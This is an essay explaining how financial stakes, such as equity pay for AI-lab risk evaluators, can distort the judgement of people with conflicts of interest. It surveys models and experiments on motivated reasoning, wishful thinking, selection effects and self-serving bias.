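# How Financial Stakes Distort Judgement, and Whether People With a Stake Can Be Trusted to Reason Well

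## What a conflict of interest is and how it could lead to error

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge something well but also stand to gain from one particular answer. Examples include a doctor who owns shares in a drug company and an auditor whose client can dismiss him. Philosophers, economists and psychologists explain in different ways how people in this position come to make wrong judgements.

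An engineer who judges whether a new product is safe enough to release may be paid partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares. Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, complained that nearly all staff at AI companies receive a substantial part of their pay this way, including the risk evaluators, who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release. Nearly everyone responsible for warning of a danger would therefore lose money by doing so. One reader commenting on the essay estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large laboratories earn 800,000 to 900,000 dollars a year, about two thirds of it in equity.

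Suppose the engineer's shares are worth $600,000 today. A successful release would raise their value to $1 million, a release that seriously harmed users would make them worthless, and holding the product back would not change their value. Suppose too that someone with nothing to gain would conclude from the test results that the chance of serious harm is one in five, and that at those odds the engineer clearly ought to say no. How might she come to approve the release anyway?

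### Primary and secondary interests

Many writers on medicine use a definition from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. His *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) distinguishes a professional's primary interest, which is the purpose of their work, from their secondary interests, which are whatever else they may want. A conflict of interest exists when there is good reason to think that circumstances create a substantial risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing judgement about the primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and an engineer's is the safety of users. The engineer's secondary interests include her shares (a financial stake) and her job, reputation and loyalty to colleagues (an institutional stake). Most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional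 decision. Thompson thinks rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more than ambition or friendship does.

Some hard choices fall outside the definition. A doctor who must either keep a patient's infection secret or warn the person the patient may infect has two duties, and either could reasonably come first. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report that draws on Thompson's work, calls this a conflict of obligation. An engineer who must weigh the users a product might injure against those it might help also has a conflict of obligation, regardless of how much her shares are worth.

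According to Thompson, the term "conflict of interest" describes a position, together with what experience has shown about people who occupy it. People often take offence at hearing that they have one and reply that they would never let money sway them, which Thompson says misses the point. The engineer has a conflict of interest from the day she receives her shares, before she has judged anything, and she still has one if every verdict she gives is correct. If the shares do distort a verdict, the proper name for that may be negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. Fung and Thompson draw the same line for public officials, who in their terms act corruptly when secondary interests dominate.

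Outsiders can seldom establish her motives, and she may not be fully aware of them herself. An inquiry thorough enough to try would also invade the privacy of many other people. Most of the people whom the product could hurt are in no position to assess her verdict, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

Conflicts of interest also vary in severity, which Thompson grades by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the gain is large relative to normal income in the profession, when the tie is long and close, and when the person has more discretion, so a laboratory technician is usually less of a worry than the scientist who runs the trial. The harm is greater when the consequences spread widely and smaller when independent reviewers can check the decision. An engineer who is paid mostly in shares and has wide latitude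 to decide what "safe enough" means has a severe conflict on this scale. But Thompson admits that he knows of no systematic evidence linking the size of a payment to the risk of bias, so the grading rests more on common sense than on measurement.

The concept can also be too broad. Fung and Thompson give the example, reported by Harvard's Ash Center, of an economist who studied education but could not work on the US government's student loan policy because she was still paying off her own student loan, as a large part of the public is. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin criticises the definition itself. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, he argues that the term had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson and the Institute of Medicine began explaining it. He would keep that older meaning, which comes from the law on people who must act for someone else's benefit.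 The engineer has a conflict of interest under either definition.

### What a stake should change

Decision theory offers a standard for judging a person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox version holds that a choice depends on two separate things: how probable she thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. She should prefer the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

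Suppose an engineer cares only about her money and does not mind risk. Releasing a product gives her a four-in-five chance of gaining $400,000 and a one-in-five chance of causing serious harm and losing $600,000, for an average gain of $200,000. With these payoffs, she would approve any product whose chance of serious harm was below 40%. An engineer who put the users first would agree with her about the facts, including the one-in-five chance of harm, but would refuse to release the product.

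A stake in an outcome should change what a person does, but not how probable they think the outcome is. Mayraz (2008) points out in *Priors and Desires* that in standard models, only a person's information can explain their beliefs, apart from random variation. But participants in experiments described in *So good it has to be true* assumed that other people engage in wishful thinking, which means judging an outcome more probable because one would gain from it.

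### Wrong verdicts from people who see the facts correctly

The engineer can reach a wrong verdict in two ways that are fully compatible with the baseline. One is by knowingly preferring her own gain. She thinks the chance of serious harm is one in five, and she accepts it because most of the harm would fall on others. She can call this "safe enough" without lying, because the phrase is partly a statement about probability and partly a decision about how much risk to tolerate, and her interest may affect only the decision. If her employer asked her only for the probability and left the decision to someone else, her selfishness would do no damage as long as she answered honestly.

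The other is deliberate misreporting, in which the engineer believes one in five but writes down one in fifty. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) gives the example of stock analysts at Morgan Stanley who went on television to recommend shares they thought were overvalued, which helped their firm win business. Lying is often selfish, as it was there, but an employee may also misreport out of loyalty or fear of a manager, with no money to gain.

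### When the belief itself goes wrong

The engineer may also come to believe that the product is safe. She reads the same test results, judges the alarming tests badly designed and the reassuring ones sound, and concludes in good faith that the chance of harm is well below one in five. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the wish for a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers the evidence. Moore and Loewenstein, borrowing from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, describe people as asking whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

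The best-known remark on the subject is by Upton Sinclair, the American novelist who ran for governor of California in 1934. He used to tell his audiences, "It is difficult to get a man to understand something ..." The quotation site WIST (2020) traces the wording to Sinclair's 1935 book about the campaign and notes that it is often misattributed to H. L. Mencken. *Long history of a famous quotation* reports that the line had already appeared in the Oakland Tribune in December 1934, in an instalment of the book. The remark is a little ambiguous, because it applies equally to a man who cannot see the point and to one who sees it but pretends not to.

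Auditing shows how hard it can be to tell these two men apart. Companies hire, pay and can dismiss the auditors who check their accounts on behalf of investors. In 1992 the American drugstore chain Phar-Mor filed for bankruptcy protection after the discovery of a fraud. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had missed $985 million of overstated earnings over three years. Investors sued, pointing out that the partner in charge had earlier lost extra profit-sharing for selling too few of the firm's services, and a jury found the firm liable on fraud charges. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, however, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argue that auditors very rarely collude with clients on purpose, and that bias usually enters while the auditor is forming a judgement. They consider the usual view, that auditors judge correctly and are tempted only when they report, naive. The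 Phar-Mor case can't show which view is right, because an honest auditor with a distorted view and a dishonest one with a clear view would have signed the same accounts. Better evidence has to come from experiments that compare public statements with private estimates, such as those in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010).

Mayraz has put the idea of a distorted belief into mathematical form. Let *p* be the probabilities that the evidence alone would support, π the probabilities that the person actually holds, and *b* and *a* what she receives if the product turns out safe or harmful. Then

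ln [π(safe) / π(harmful)] = ln [*p*(safe) / *p*(harmful)] + ψ(*b* − *a*).

The last term takes the place of new evidence in Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, so the payoff acts as if it were evidence. The number ψ sets the strength and direction of this effect. It is zero for someone who meets the baseline, positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. In the engineer's case, the evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 that the product is safe, and if she releases it, *b* − *a* is $1 million. If ψ is 1 per million dollars, her odds rise to nearly 11 to 1, and her estimate of the chance of harm falls from 20% to about 8%. A stake distorts judgement most when the evidence is least conclusive. Had the evidence given odds of 99 to 1, the same stake would have lowered her estimate only from 1% to about 0.4%.

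Mayraz uses a picnic to illustrate a stranger consequence. An optimist who has decided to go has a stake in the weather, so they grow more confident of sunshine, which makes the decision look even wiser. Someone staying at home has no such stake and reads the forecast without bias. If the picnic depends on a sick friend's recovery, news of the friend's health changes the optimist's opinion about rain, though it has no bearing on the weather. By the same reasoning, a larger grant of shares would lower the engineer's estimate of the danger even if the test results stayed the same.

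This is a model, and experiments are needed to show whether ψ is above zero for real professionals. It also applies only where the payoff depends on the fact itself. An engineer who could sell her shares the week after release, and who cared about nothing else, would profit equally from a safe product and a dangerous one, so the formula predicts no distortion. Psychologists' concept of motivated reasoning is broader, because wanting to be able to say "safe" with a clear conscience may be enough to distort her judgement.

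### Selection

The stake may have influenced which engineers the company employs rather than how any one engineer reasons. Suppose opinions about the product differed from the start, and the company hired and promoted people who already thought it safe, while the worried ones left or never applied. Those who remain can then truthfully say that money did not change their minds.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, find this pattern in the history of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. The manufacturers funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle began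 to find deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views were the same before and after the funding, went on to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

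The money may still have influenced Morganroth, if only by keeping him from changing his mind. To exclude this possibility, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who update their beliefs correctly and cannot be swayed by funding. The researchers use different methods, some of which favor the drug. Industry pays for extra trials by the researchers whose methods favor it most, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. Even modest funding made the community markedly less likely to settle on the better treatment. When all the researchers used the same method, industry could not select among them and the effect disappeared. The simulation shows that selection alone can mislead a field of honest researchers, but not that it was the main cause in the case of the heart drugs.

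### Why the remedies differ

Penalties suit people who act knowingly. If a $2 million fine were certain to follow any harmful release, the engineer who cares only about money would now approve a product only if she thought the chance of harm was below about 13%, so she would hold it back if she thought the chance was one in five. A penalty for false reports can deter a liar in the same way, but Moore and Loewenstein doubt that it often does. Investigators detect few offences, and the punishment is distant and uncertain while the reward is immediate.

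The fine does not deter the sincere engineer, who puts the chance of harm at 8%, below the new limit, and so approves the product. In Mayraz's model, the fine may even make release look more attractive to her. Because it makes a harmful outcome worse for her, it strengthens her wish to believe that the product is safe, and with the figures used here her estimate of the danger drops to about 1%. Mayraz derives the same result for crime, where a heavier punishment can encourage an optimistic offender. Real people may not react this way, but Bazerman and colleagues make a simpler point that does not depend on the model. Threats and moral appeals are meant to stop people from choosing to deceive, and the sincere person has not chosen to deceive anyone. For example, the American accountants' code of ethics forbade members to "knowingly misrepresent facts", but an auditor who believes inaccurate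 accounts can approve them without breaking that rule.

Giving up the shares before she looks at the evidence (divestment) might help her, as might leaving the decision to somebody else (recusal). Divestment would also remove the financial motive of the liar and of the engineer who knowingly puts herself first, although the institutional stake would remain in each case.

Paying employees in cash would do nothing about selection. An engineer whom the company hired because she already thought the product safe will still think so on a cash salary. The remedy has to be in who chooses the evaluators and from what range of opinion, but even that can go wrong. Holman and Bruner added an independent funder to their simulation that supported the most productive researchers, regardless of who had funded them before. This made matters worse, because industry had already paid for much of that productivity.

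## How wanting a conclusion can change a belief

People can't usually believe something just by deciding to, so some process must lead an engineer from worrying test results to a sincere belief that the product is safe. Kunda thought the debate over whether wishes affect reasoning had lasted so long partly because psychologists had neglected how they might do so. Her account of that process is still the usual starting point.

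### Building a case for the welcome answer

According to Kunda, a person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine these into new theories. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for instance, may recall more of her successes than her failures and then work out why a person with her character is likely to succeed. She feels objective, and doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to.

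The engineer's reasoning could go wrong at several points. She may ask whether the alarming test was badly designed without asking the same about the reassuring ones, and so look into that test's known faults rather than the records of similar products that failed. She may also hold welcome evidence to a lower standard. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes two relevant experiments. In Thaler (2024), participants received messages from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they trusted messages too much when these favoured their political party or their own performance. Bolte and Fan (2024) found that people were readier to treat flattering reports about themselves as independent information than otherwise identical unflattering ones. Yet the participants' final beliefs about their own test scores were not significantly slanted, so a bias at one step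 does not always affect the conclusion.

A wish can also affect when the engineer stops looking. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argued that people with different wishes reason in much the same way but stop at different points. The engineer might consider possible explanations for the alarming result and stop when she reached a harmless one. Kunda allowed for this, but she thought that wishes could also change which beliefs and rules people consider.

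Kunda's most direct evidence concerns memory. She and two colleagues led some participants to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. When asked to recall past behaviour, those who now valued introversion came up with more introverted memories, and in a further study, participants led to value introversion produced such memories faster. In other experiments, people who had heard that brushing their teeth or drinking caffeine was bad for them reported having done less of it lately than people who had heard it was good for them. Kunda concedes that participants in the toothbrushing experiment may instead have changed their attitude without realising it and then inferred from it what they must have done.

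The need for a justification limits how far beliefs can shift. Extraverts who had learned to value introversion shifted their view of themselves a little, but still saw themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts saw themselves. In an older experiment, people who had agreed to endorse a law restricting free speech became less opposed to it, but still opposed it. Similarly, an engineer who wants a design to work can believe that it does much more easily after a handful of ambiguous test results than after the prototype has caught fire.

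Kunda also considers people who only want to be right. People who expect to justify their judgement to others tend to reason more carefully and show less bias, but in Philip Tetlock's experiments this happened only when they knew they would have to justify it before they saw the evidence. Telling the engineer that she will have to defend her verdict may therefore not help if she has already read the results. Extra care also does not always help. In another of Tetlock's studies, participants who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information.

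### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, argue that people keep false beliefs, even though these lead to bad decisions, because expecting a good future makes them happier now. In their model, people hold the beliefs that best balance this pleasure against the harm from worse decisions.

In this model, some optimism nearly always leaves a person better off. Someone with accurate beliefs makes the best available decision, so a slight departure from accuracy does almost no harm, while the pleasure grows in proportion to the optimism. Suppose that *x* units of optimism add 10*x* units of pleasure but lose *x*² units through bad decisions. One unit of optimism then adds 10 and loses 1. The best amount is five units, which add 50 and lose 25. At ten units, the gain and the loss are both 100, so the person is no better off than with accurate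 beliefs.

If this is right, we should expect people to deceive themselves least when their mistakes would hurt them most. They can still deceive themselves about important decisions when the harm would fall on others. An engineer who would lose her own savings in an accident has a reason to judge the risk accurately, but she has much less reason to do so if the accident would hurt only strangers, unless she cares about them.

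Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole had earlier argued, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), that optimism can be useful. Someone who fears she will give up on a hard task too soon has a reason to forget discouraging news about her ability, because confidence will keep her going. But that confidence later leads her to persist with tasks that are beyond her. And if she knows that she tends to forget bad news, she can't entirely trust her cheerful memories.

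### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou extended the idea to organisations in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, whether a group member faces up to bad news depends on what the other members do, because they all share the consequences.

Suppose ten engineers own shares in the same company, and one of them sees evidence that its product is dangerous. Denying the evidence would cost her $50,000 in effort wasted on a doomed project, but it would also spare her the dread of a loss, which is worth a tenth of that loss to her. If her colleagues accept the evidence and halt the project, she stands to lose $100,000. Denial would spare her only $10,000 worth of dread, less than it would cost her, so she accepts the evidence too. If her colleagues continue the project, the company will collapse and she will lose $600,000 whatever she does. Denial would then spare her $60,000 worth of dread,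 more than it would cost her, so she joins them in denial. The same ten people could therefore all accept the evidence or all deny it, and in either case each would be responding sensibly to the others.

Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". It arises when other people's denial makes a bad situation worse. If their misplaced confidence does some good, for instance because they work harder and partly rescue the project, the truth is easier to bear and denial tends not to spread. In a hierarchy, denial tends to spread from managers to subordinates, because managers' mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect managers. The model also explains why a group might promise in advance to protect dissenters and then punish one who speaks up, because by then the dissenter is undermining a belief that the others value.

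Misplaced optimism can also spread among people who have no wish to deceive themselves. In *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, Seybert (2009) ran experimental financial markets in which people bet heavily on the outcomes they wanted. Other traders took these bets as a sign that the bettors knew something, so trading made the group's beliefs more optimistic instead of correcting them. Colleagues who see an engineer put her own money into the company's shares could make the same mistake.

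### Payoffs that act like evidence

Mayraz doubts that people strike any such bargain with themselves. In his model a person does not choose her beliefs, and she tries to make good decisions with the ones she has. The formula for the odds in the previous section is a special case, for two outcomes, of a more general one. If *s* is any possible state of the world and *f*(*s*) is her payoff in it, then, with the other symbols as before,

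π(*s*) ∝ *p*(*s*) · exp[ψ*f*(*s*)].

The sign ∝ means that she rescales the results to add up to one. If ψ is positive, the weight on each state rises exponentially with its payoff.

Suppose the true chance of harm is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a safe outcome would leave the engineer $1 million better off than a harmful one. If ψ is again 1 per million dollars, she multiplies the odds of harm by 1/*e*, or about 0.37, and arrives at about 3.9%. With $2 million at stake, the multiplier is 1/*e*², or about 0.14, and she arrives at about 1.5%. A company rule against releasing any product with more than a 5% chance of harm would not stop her in either case, even though she applies it honestly.

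Mayraz derives the formula from four assumptions. People don't distort what they are certain of, and small changes in payoff have only small effects on belief. Changing the payoff of one state doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other states. Only differences in payoff matter, so a cash salary that the engineer receives whatever happens would not affect her beliefs. He calls these simplifying assumptions, and real people may not fit them. Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, starts from different axioms, but in his model too a person gives too much weight to the states in which what she already owns pays best.

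The two kinds of model differ most clearly about accuracy incentives, which are payments for being right. Mayraz works out what each implies for someone who predicts a price and also gains if the price is high. If she chooses her beliefs as Brunnermeier and Parker suppose, her prediction will be too high by

[η / (1 − η)] · κσ² / α,

where κ is the size of her stake, σ² is her uncertainty about the price, α is the scale of the payment for accuracy and η is the weight she puts on pleasant anticipation. In his own model the error is ψκσ². In both, the error grows with the stake and with uncertainty. But α appears only in the formula for chosen beliefs, where a payment five times as large cuts the error to a fifth.

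### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011, *Wishful Thinking*) tested whether wanting a price to be high or low changes what people predict. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied economics, finance or business. Each student looked at charts of past wheat prices, adapted from real share prices, and predicted the price on a later day. Each session was randomly assigned to be all "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, or all "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

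Prices could range from £4,000 to £16,000, and the farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers'. That average excludes 13 students who admitted to slanting their answers on purpose. Including them reduces the gap to £390. The gap was £635 on the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the others, as both kinds of model imply. Larger accuracy bonuses did not reduce the gap, which was £298 with the smallest bonus and £645 with the largest, though the rise may have been due to chance. These figures count against the prediction that a fivefold bonus cuts the bias to a fifth, but they are weaker evidence against models in which the bias falls more gradually.

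The gap was larger among the more confident students, which suggests that it did not arise because students thought the task hopeless and wrote down whatever number they liked. If it had, the least confident students should have shown the largest gap. However, the amounts of money were small, and only two of the twelve sessions used a different stake, too few to show whether the bias grows with what people stand to gain.

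### Shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 participants, using threats as well as prizes. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 0.15 seconds and said whether it leaned left or right. Before each flash, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock a few seconds later, whatever they answered. They earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to report what they saw.

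Participants were right 72.3% of the time about safe patterns and 68.6% of the time about dangerous ones. In three further experiments, all online, the danger was losing money from a sum they had received at the start. The differences in accuracy were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. As in Mayraz's experiment, the bias was larger when the evidence was harder to read.

Accuracy payments again did little to reduce the bias. In the experiment with the largest bias, the difference was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10p and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. People did care about the money, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder, but the flash was too brief for the effort to help them see better. In the fourth experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Those who said they sometimes counted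 the dots showed less bias when the payment was high. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and had little bias to reduce. Paying people to be right seems to reduce bias only when it leads them to collect better evidence.

Engelmann and colleagues expected people to weigh the comfort of a belief against its drawbacks. The results led them to a different model, in which self-deception has no drawbacks up to a limit set by the evidence and is impossible beyond it. This is close to Kunda's view but fits less well with Mayraz's formula, in which the distortion keeps growing with the stake. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made participants more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance.

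Judging a flash on a screen is also very different from conducting a safety review that takes weeks. In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2019) described what they had measured as an instantaneous kind of self-deception, and thought payments might matter more in slow, deliberate reasoning.

### Do gains have the same effect as losses?

The fifth experiment compared losses and gains directly. Half of its 600 participants began with £16 and lost 50p whenever one pattern appeared. The other half began with nothing and gained 50p whenever the other pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The group facing losses was biased towards the welcome answer by about 14 points, while the group hoping for gains was biased towards the unwelcome answer by about 5 points.

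Mayraz's formula cannot explain this result, because the difference in payoff between the two patterns was the same in both groups. If people feel losses more strongly than gains, the bias should be stronger under losses, but it should not reverse under gains. Hedging may be part of the explanation, since a participant who answers "no gain" still receives the accuracy payment if she is right. Consistent with this, the pessimism was small and no longer significant among people who described themselves as fond of risk. But Mayraz's farmers and bakers could have hedged in the same way, and their predictions still leaned towards what they wanted.

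An attempt to repeat his experiment produced the opposite result. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, had 181 people make similar predictions online, and the bakers predicted prices $427 higher than the farmers did, though the design differed in several ways. Participants earned $10 for a prediction within $50 of the true price, and the paper mentions no payment linked to the farmer's or baker's profit, so participants may have had little reason to hope for a high or low price. In a separate experiment, Huseynov and colleagues did find optimism among cattle producers who predicted the prices of bulls, but it disappeared once the producers saw figures on each animal's breeding value.

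Other research on money and wishful thinking is just as mixed. Engelmann and colleagues report that Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and that Barron (2021) found no tendency to give good news about winning a prize more weight than bad news. A meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl (2007) found that people who had to name the most likely outcome leaned towards the one they wanted, but found no such tendency in their confidence or stated probabilities. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, suggested that having a stake arouses people and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016) tried to reproduce this kind of result and failed.

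The evidence is therefore much stronger for feared losses than for hoped-for gains. Owning shares can involve either. An engineer who already counts her shares as savings could lose money if the product proves dangerous, while a new recruit whose shares will be worth something only after a successful release is hoping for a gain. All the experiments described here used far smaller sums than these employees have at stake.

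### Could it be ordinary updating?

In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning argued that all of its findings had an innocent explanation, because people who reach self-serving conclusions may just have started from different beliefs. Suppose two engineers see a test result that is four times as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is safe. Before the test, the first thought the chance of danger was 5% and the second thought it was 30%. By Bayes' rule, the first should now put it at about 17% and the second at about 63%. If the first also owns shares in the company, an observer might blame her shares for her lower estimate, although she has made no mistake in reasoning and may have bought them because she already believed in the product. She may also be right to look harder for faults in a test that contradicts much of what she knows.

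To test whether a stake changes a belief, researchers have to separate the stake from the earlier belief. Knox and Inkster (1968), a well-known study of racegoers, partly did this. It found that people were more confident in a horse just after betting on it than just before, though they had presumably learned nothing new about the horse. But a bet also tests the bettor's judgement, so the change could reflect a wish to feel clever as much as a wish for money.

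Mayraz avoided both problems by assigning the stakes at random. His farmers and bakers should have started with the same beliefs on average, they saw the same charts, and neither group had picked a side to defend. Engelmann and colleagues changed which direction was dangerous from one set of trials to the next, so that they could compare each participant with herself. They also included trials in which nobody could lose anything. Accuracy in those trials was between that for safe patterns and that for dangerous ones, as wishful thinking would produce. If fear had merely made people careless, accuracy should have been clearly higher without a threat than on average with one, but it was about the same or only slightly higher. The result also did not depend on participants who wrongly thought that their answers could cause a loss.

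Random assignment makes groups' earlier beliefs equal on average but doesn't reveal what they are. In Qiao's experiment, participants received the starting probabilities along with the evidence. A computer picked one of two urns and drew a coloured ball from it, and the participant stated how likely it was that the ball had come from urn X. The urns could have either of two sets of contents, so the same ball could be evidence for X under one set and against it under the other. Each participant worked through the same problems twice, once when their payment didn't depend on which urn was picked and once when they were paid more if it was X.

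The larger payment raised the stated probability of X by only 1.7 percentage points on average, and most of the effect came from a minority of participants. More than 60% took both explanations into account, as Bayes' rule requires, and the payment shifted their estimates by about half a point. About 17% chose whichever explanation fitted the ball best and ignored the other. Their estimates shifted by 8.4 points, perhaps because even a small influence can make such a person switch explanations, which changes the whole estimate. An engineer would be reasoning in the same way if she attributed an alarming result entirely to a faulty sensor or entirely to a faulty product, without giving each some probability.

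## Whether people with a stake lie or believe what they say

An engineer who wrongly tells her managers that a product is safe may be lying or may believe it. Asking her won't show which, because she would give the same answer in both cases. Some of Mayraz's students admitted to slanting their price predictions on purpose, but others may have done the same without admitting it. A better test is to vary when people learn of their stake.

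### Learning of the stake before or after the evidence

Suppose two engineers read the same ambiguous test report, and each will receive a bonus if the company releases the product. The first learns about the bonus before she opens the report, and the second only after she has finished it. Both know the same things by the time they give their verdicts.

Two engineers might both stand to gain if a product is judged safe, but one learns this before she reviews the evidence and the other only after she has formed her opinion. If they are lying, or knowingly putting their own gain ahead of a danger they see, both will call the product safe, because they only need to know about the stake by the time they speak. But if a stake changes how people read the evidence, it should affect the first engineer much more than the second. When people who learn of a stake early give more self-interested verdicts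 than people who learn of it late, this suggests that the stake changed how they judged the evidence.

The test can err in both directions. An engineer who hears about the bonus late can still think back over the report and recall the reassuring parts best, so the test may miss some sincere mistakes. An engineer who hears about it early may avoid forming an opinion, and then say "safe" without believing it or feeling that she is lying. Some experimenters therefore also ask people what they believe and pay them for being right.

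### Two sides of a road accident

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same 27 pages about a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued the driver of a car for $100,000 after they collided. A random draw decided who played the plaintiff and who played the defendant. Each pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both players lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they went without agreeing. If they never agreed, the plaintiff received the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same pages.

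Before bargaining, the players guessed the size of that award. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students could earn money or course credit by guessing close to the actual figure of $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who bargained in the ordinary way, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) reported a gap of about $14,500 in an earlier version that didn't reward accuracy. Babcock and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, a tendency to judge as true or fair whatever benefits oneself.

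The players' optimism cost them money. More than a third of these pairs failed to settle, although delay was expensive for both sides. Across the whole experiment, the two players' guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

Overstating a guess could only reduce a player's reward for accuracy, which suggests that most players meant what they wrote. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer also varied when players learned which side they were on, telling some before they read the file and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides from the start disagreed more about the judge's award and about what would be fair, and they failed to settle more often. If the players had been lying, they would have behaved the same way regardless of when they learned their side.

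In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment and got largely similar results, though the effects were smaller. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares the two studies in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The order changed the gap in guesses about the judge by 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in the repeat. It changed the gap in views of a fair settlement by 1.09 in the original and 0.65 in the repeat. In both studies the effect was larger for fairness, on which people can disagree without either being provably wrong.

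Babcock and colleagues also asked 23 of their pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they bargained. The average gap between the two guesses fell to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. This probably wouldn't work on liars, because a plaintiff who privately expected $30,000 but claimed to expect $50,000 would already know what was wrong with her case. In their review *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from evaluating the evidence selectively. They also report finding it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where it made strikes more likely.

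### Arguing for a side

The players in the lawsuit had both money at stake and a side to defend, and either could have biased their reading of the case. Competitive debating separates the two, since debaters have a side to defend but no money at stake. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a proposal, and everyone knows this, so nobody can take their assignment as a hint about which side is right. The debaters then have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up.

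Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain statements were to be true. In a debate about whether to regret freedom of movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free travel area did their country more harm than good. If true, this would help the side attacking free movement. The researchers also asked each debater how well teams arguing the same side would do in the other rooms, where that debater's own skill could make no difference. More accurate answers gave a better chance of a cash prize.

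At the start of the competition, before anyone knew the topics, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought a factual claim that helped their side was about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in other debates. After an hour of listening to the opposing arguments, they could name more of them than before, but the gap in factual beliefs was still about 5 points and the gap in confidence was about 8. Most of the gap in factual beliefs remained at the end of the qualifying rounds, on the second day.

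Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience, compared with 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters were just as overconfident about their side's chances. The debaters also had little to gain by misleading the researchers. Schwardmann and colleagues compared them with the competition's judges, who answered the same questions without having a side, and estimated that the debaters' bias lost them about €2 on average when the prize was €50.

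Averaged across all their measures, the effect was about a fifth of the size Schwardmann and colleagues calculated from earlier laboratory experiments on people who argue or negotiate for a side. To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may prefer to publish large effects and that experimenters may choose topics on which opinions change easily. When debaters divided money between charities, they did not clearly favour those on their own side until after the debate, and then only slightly.

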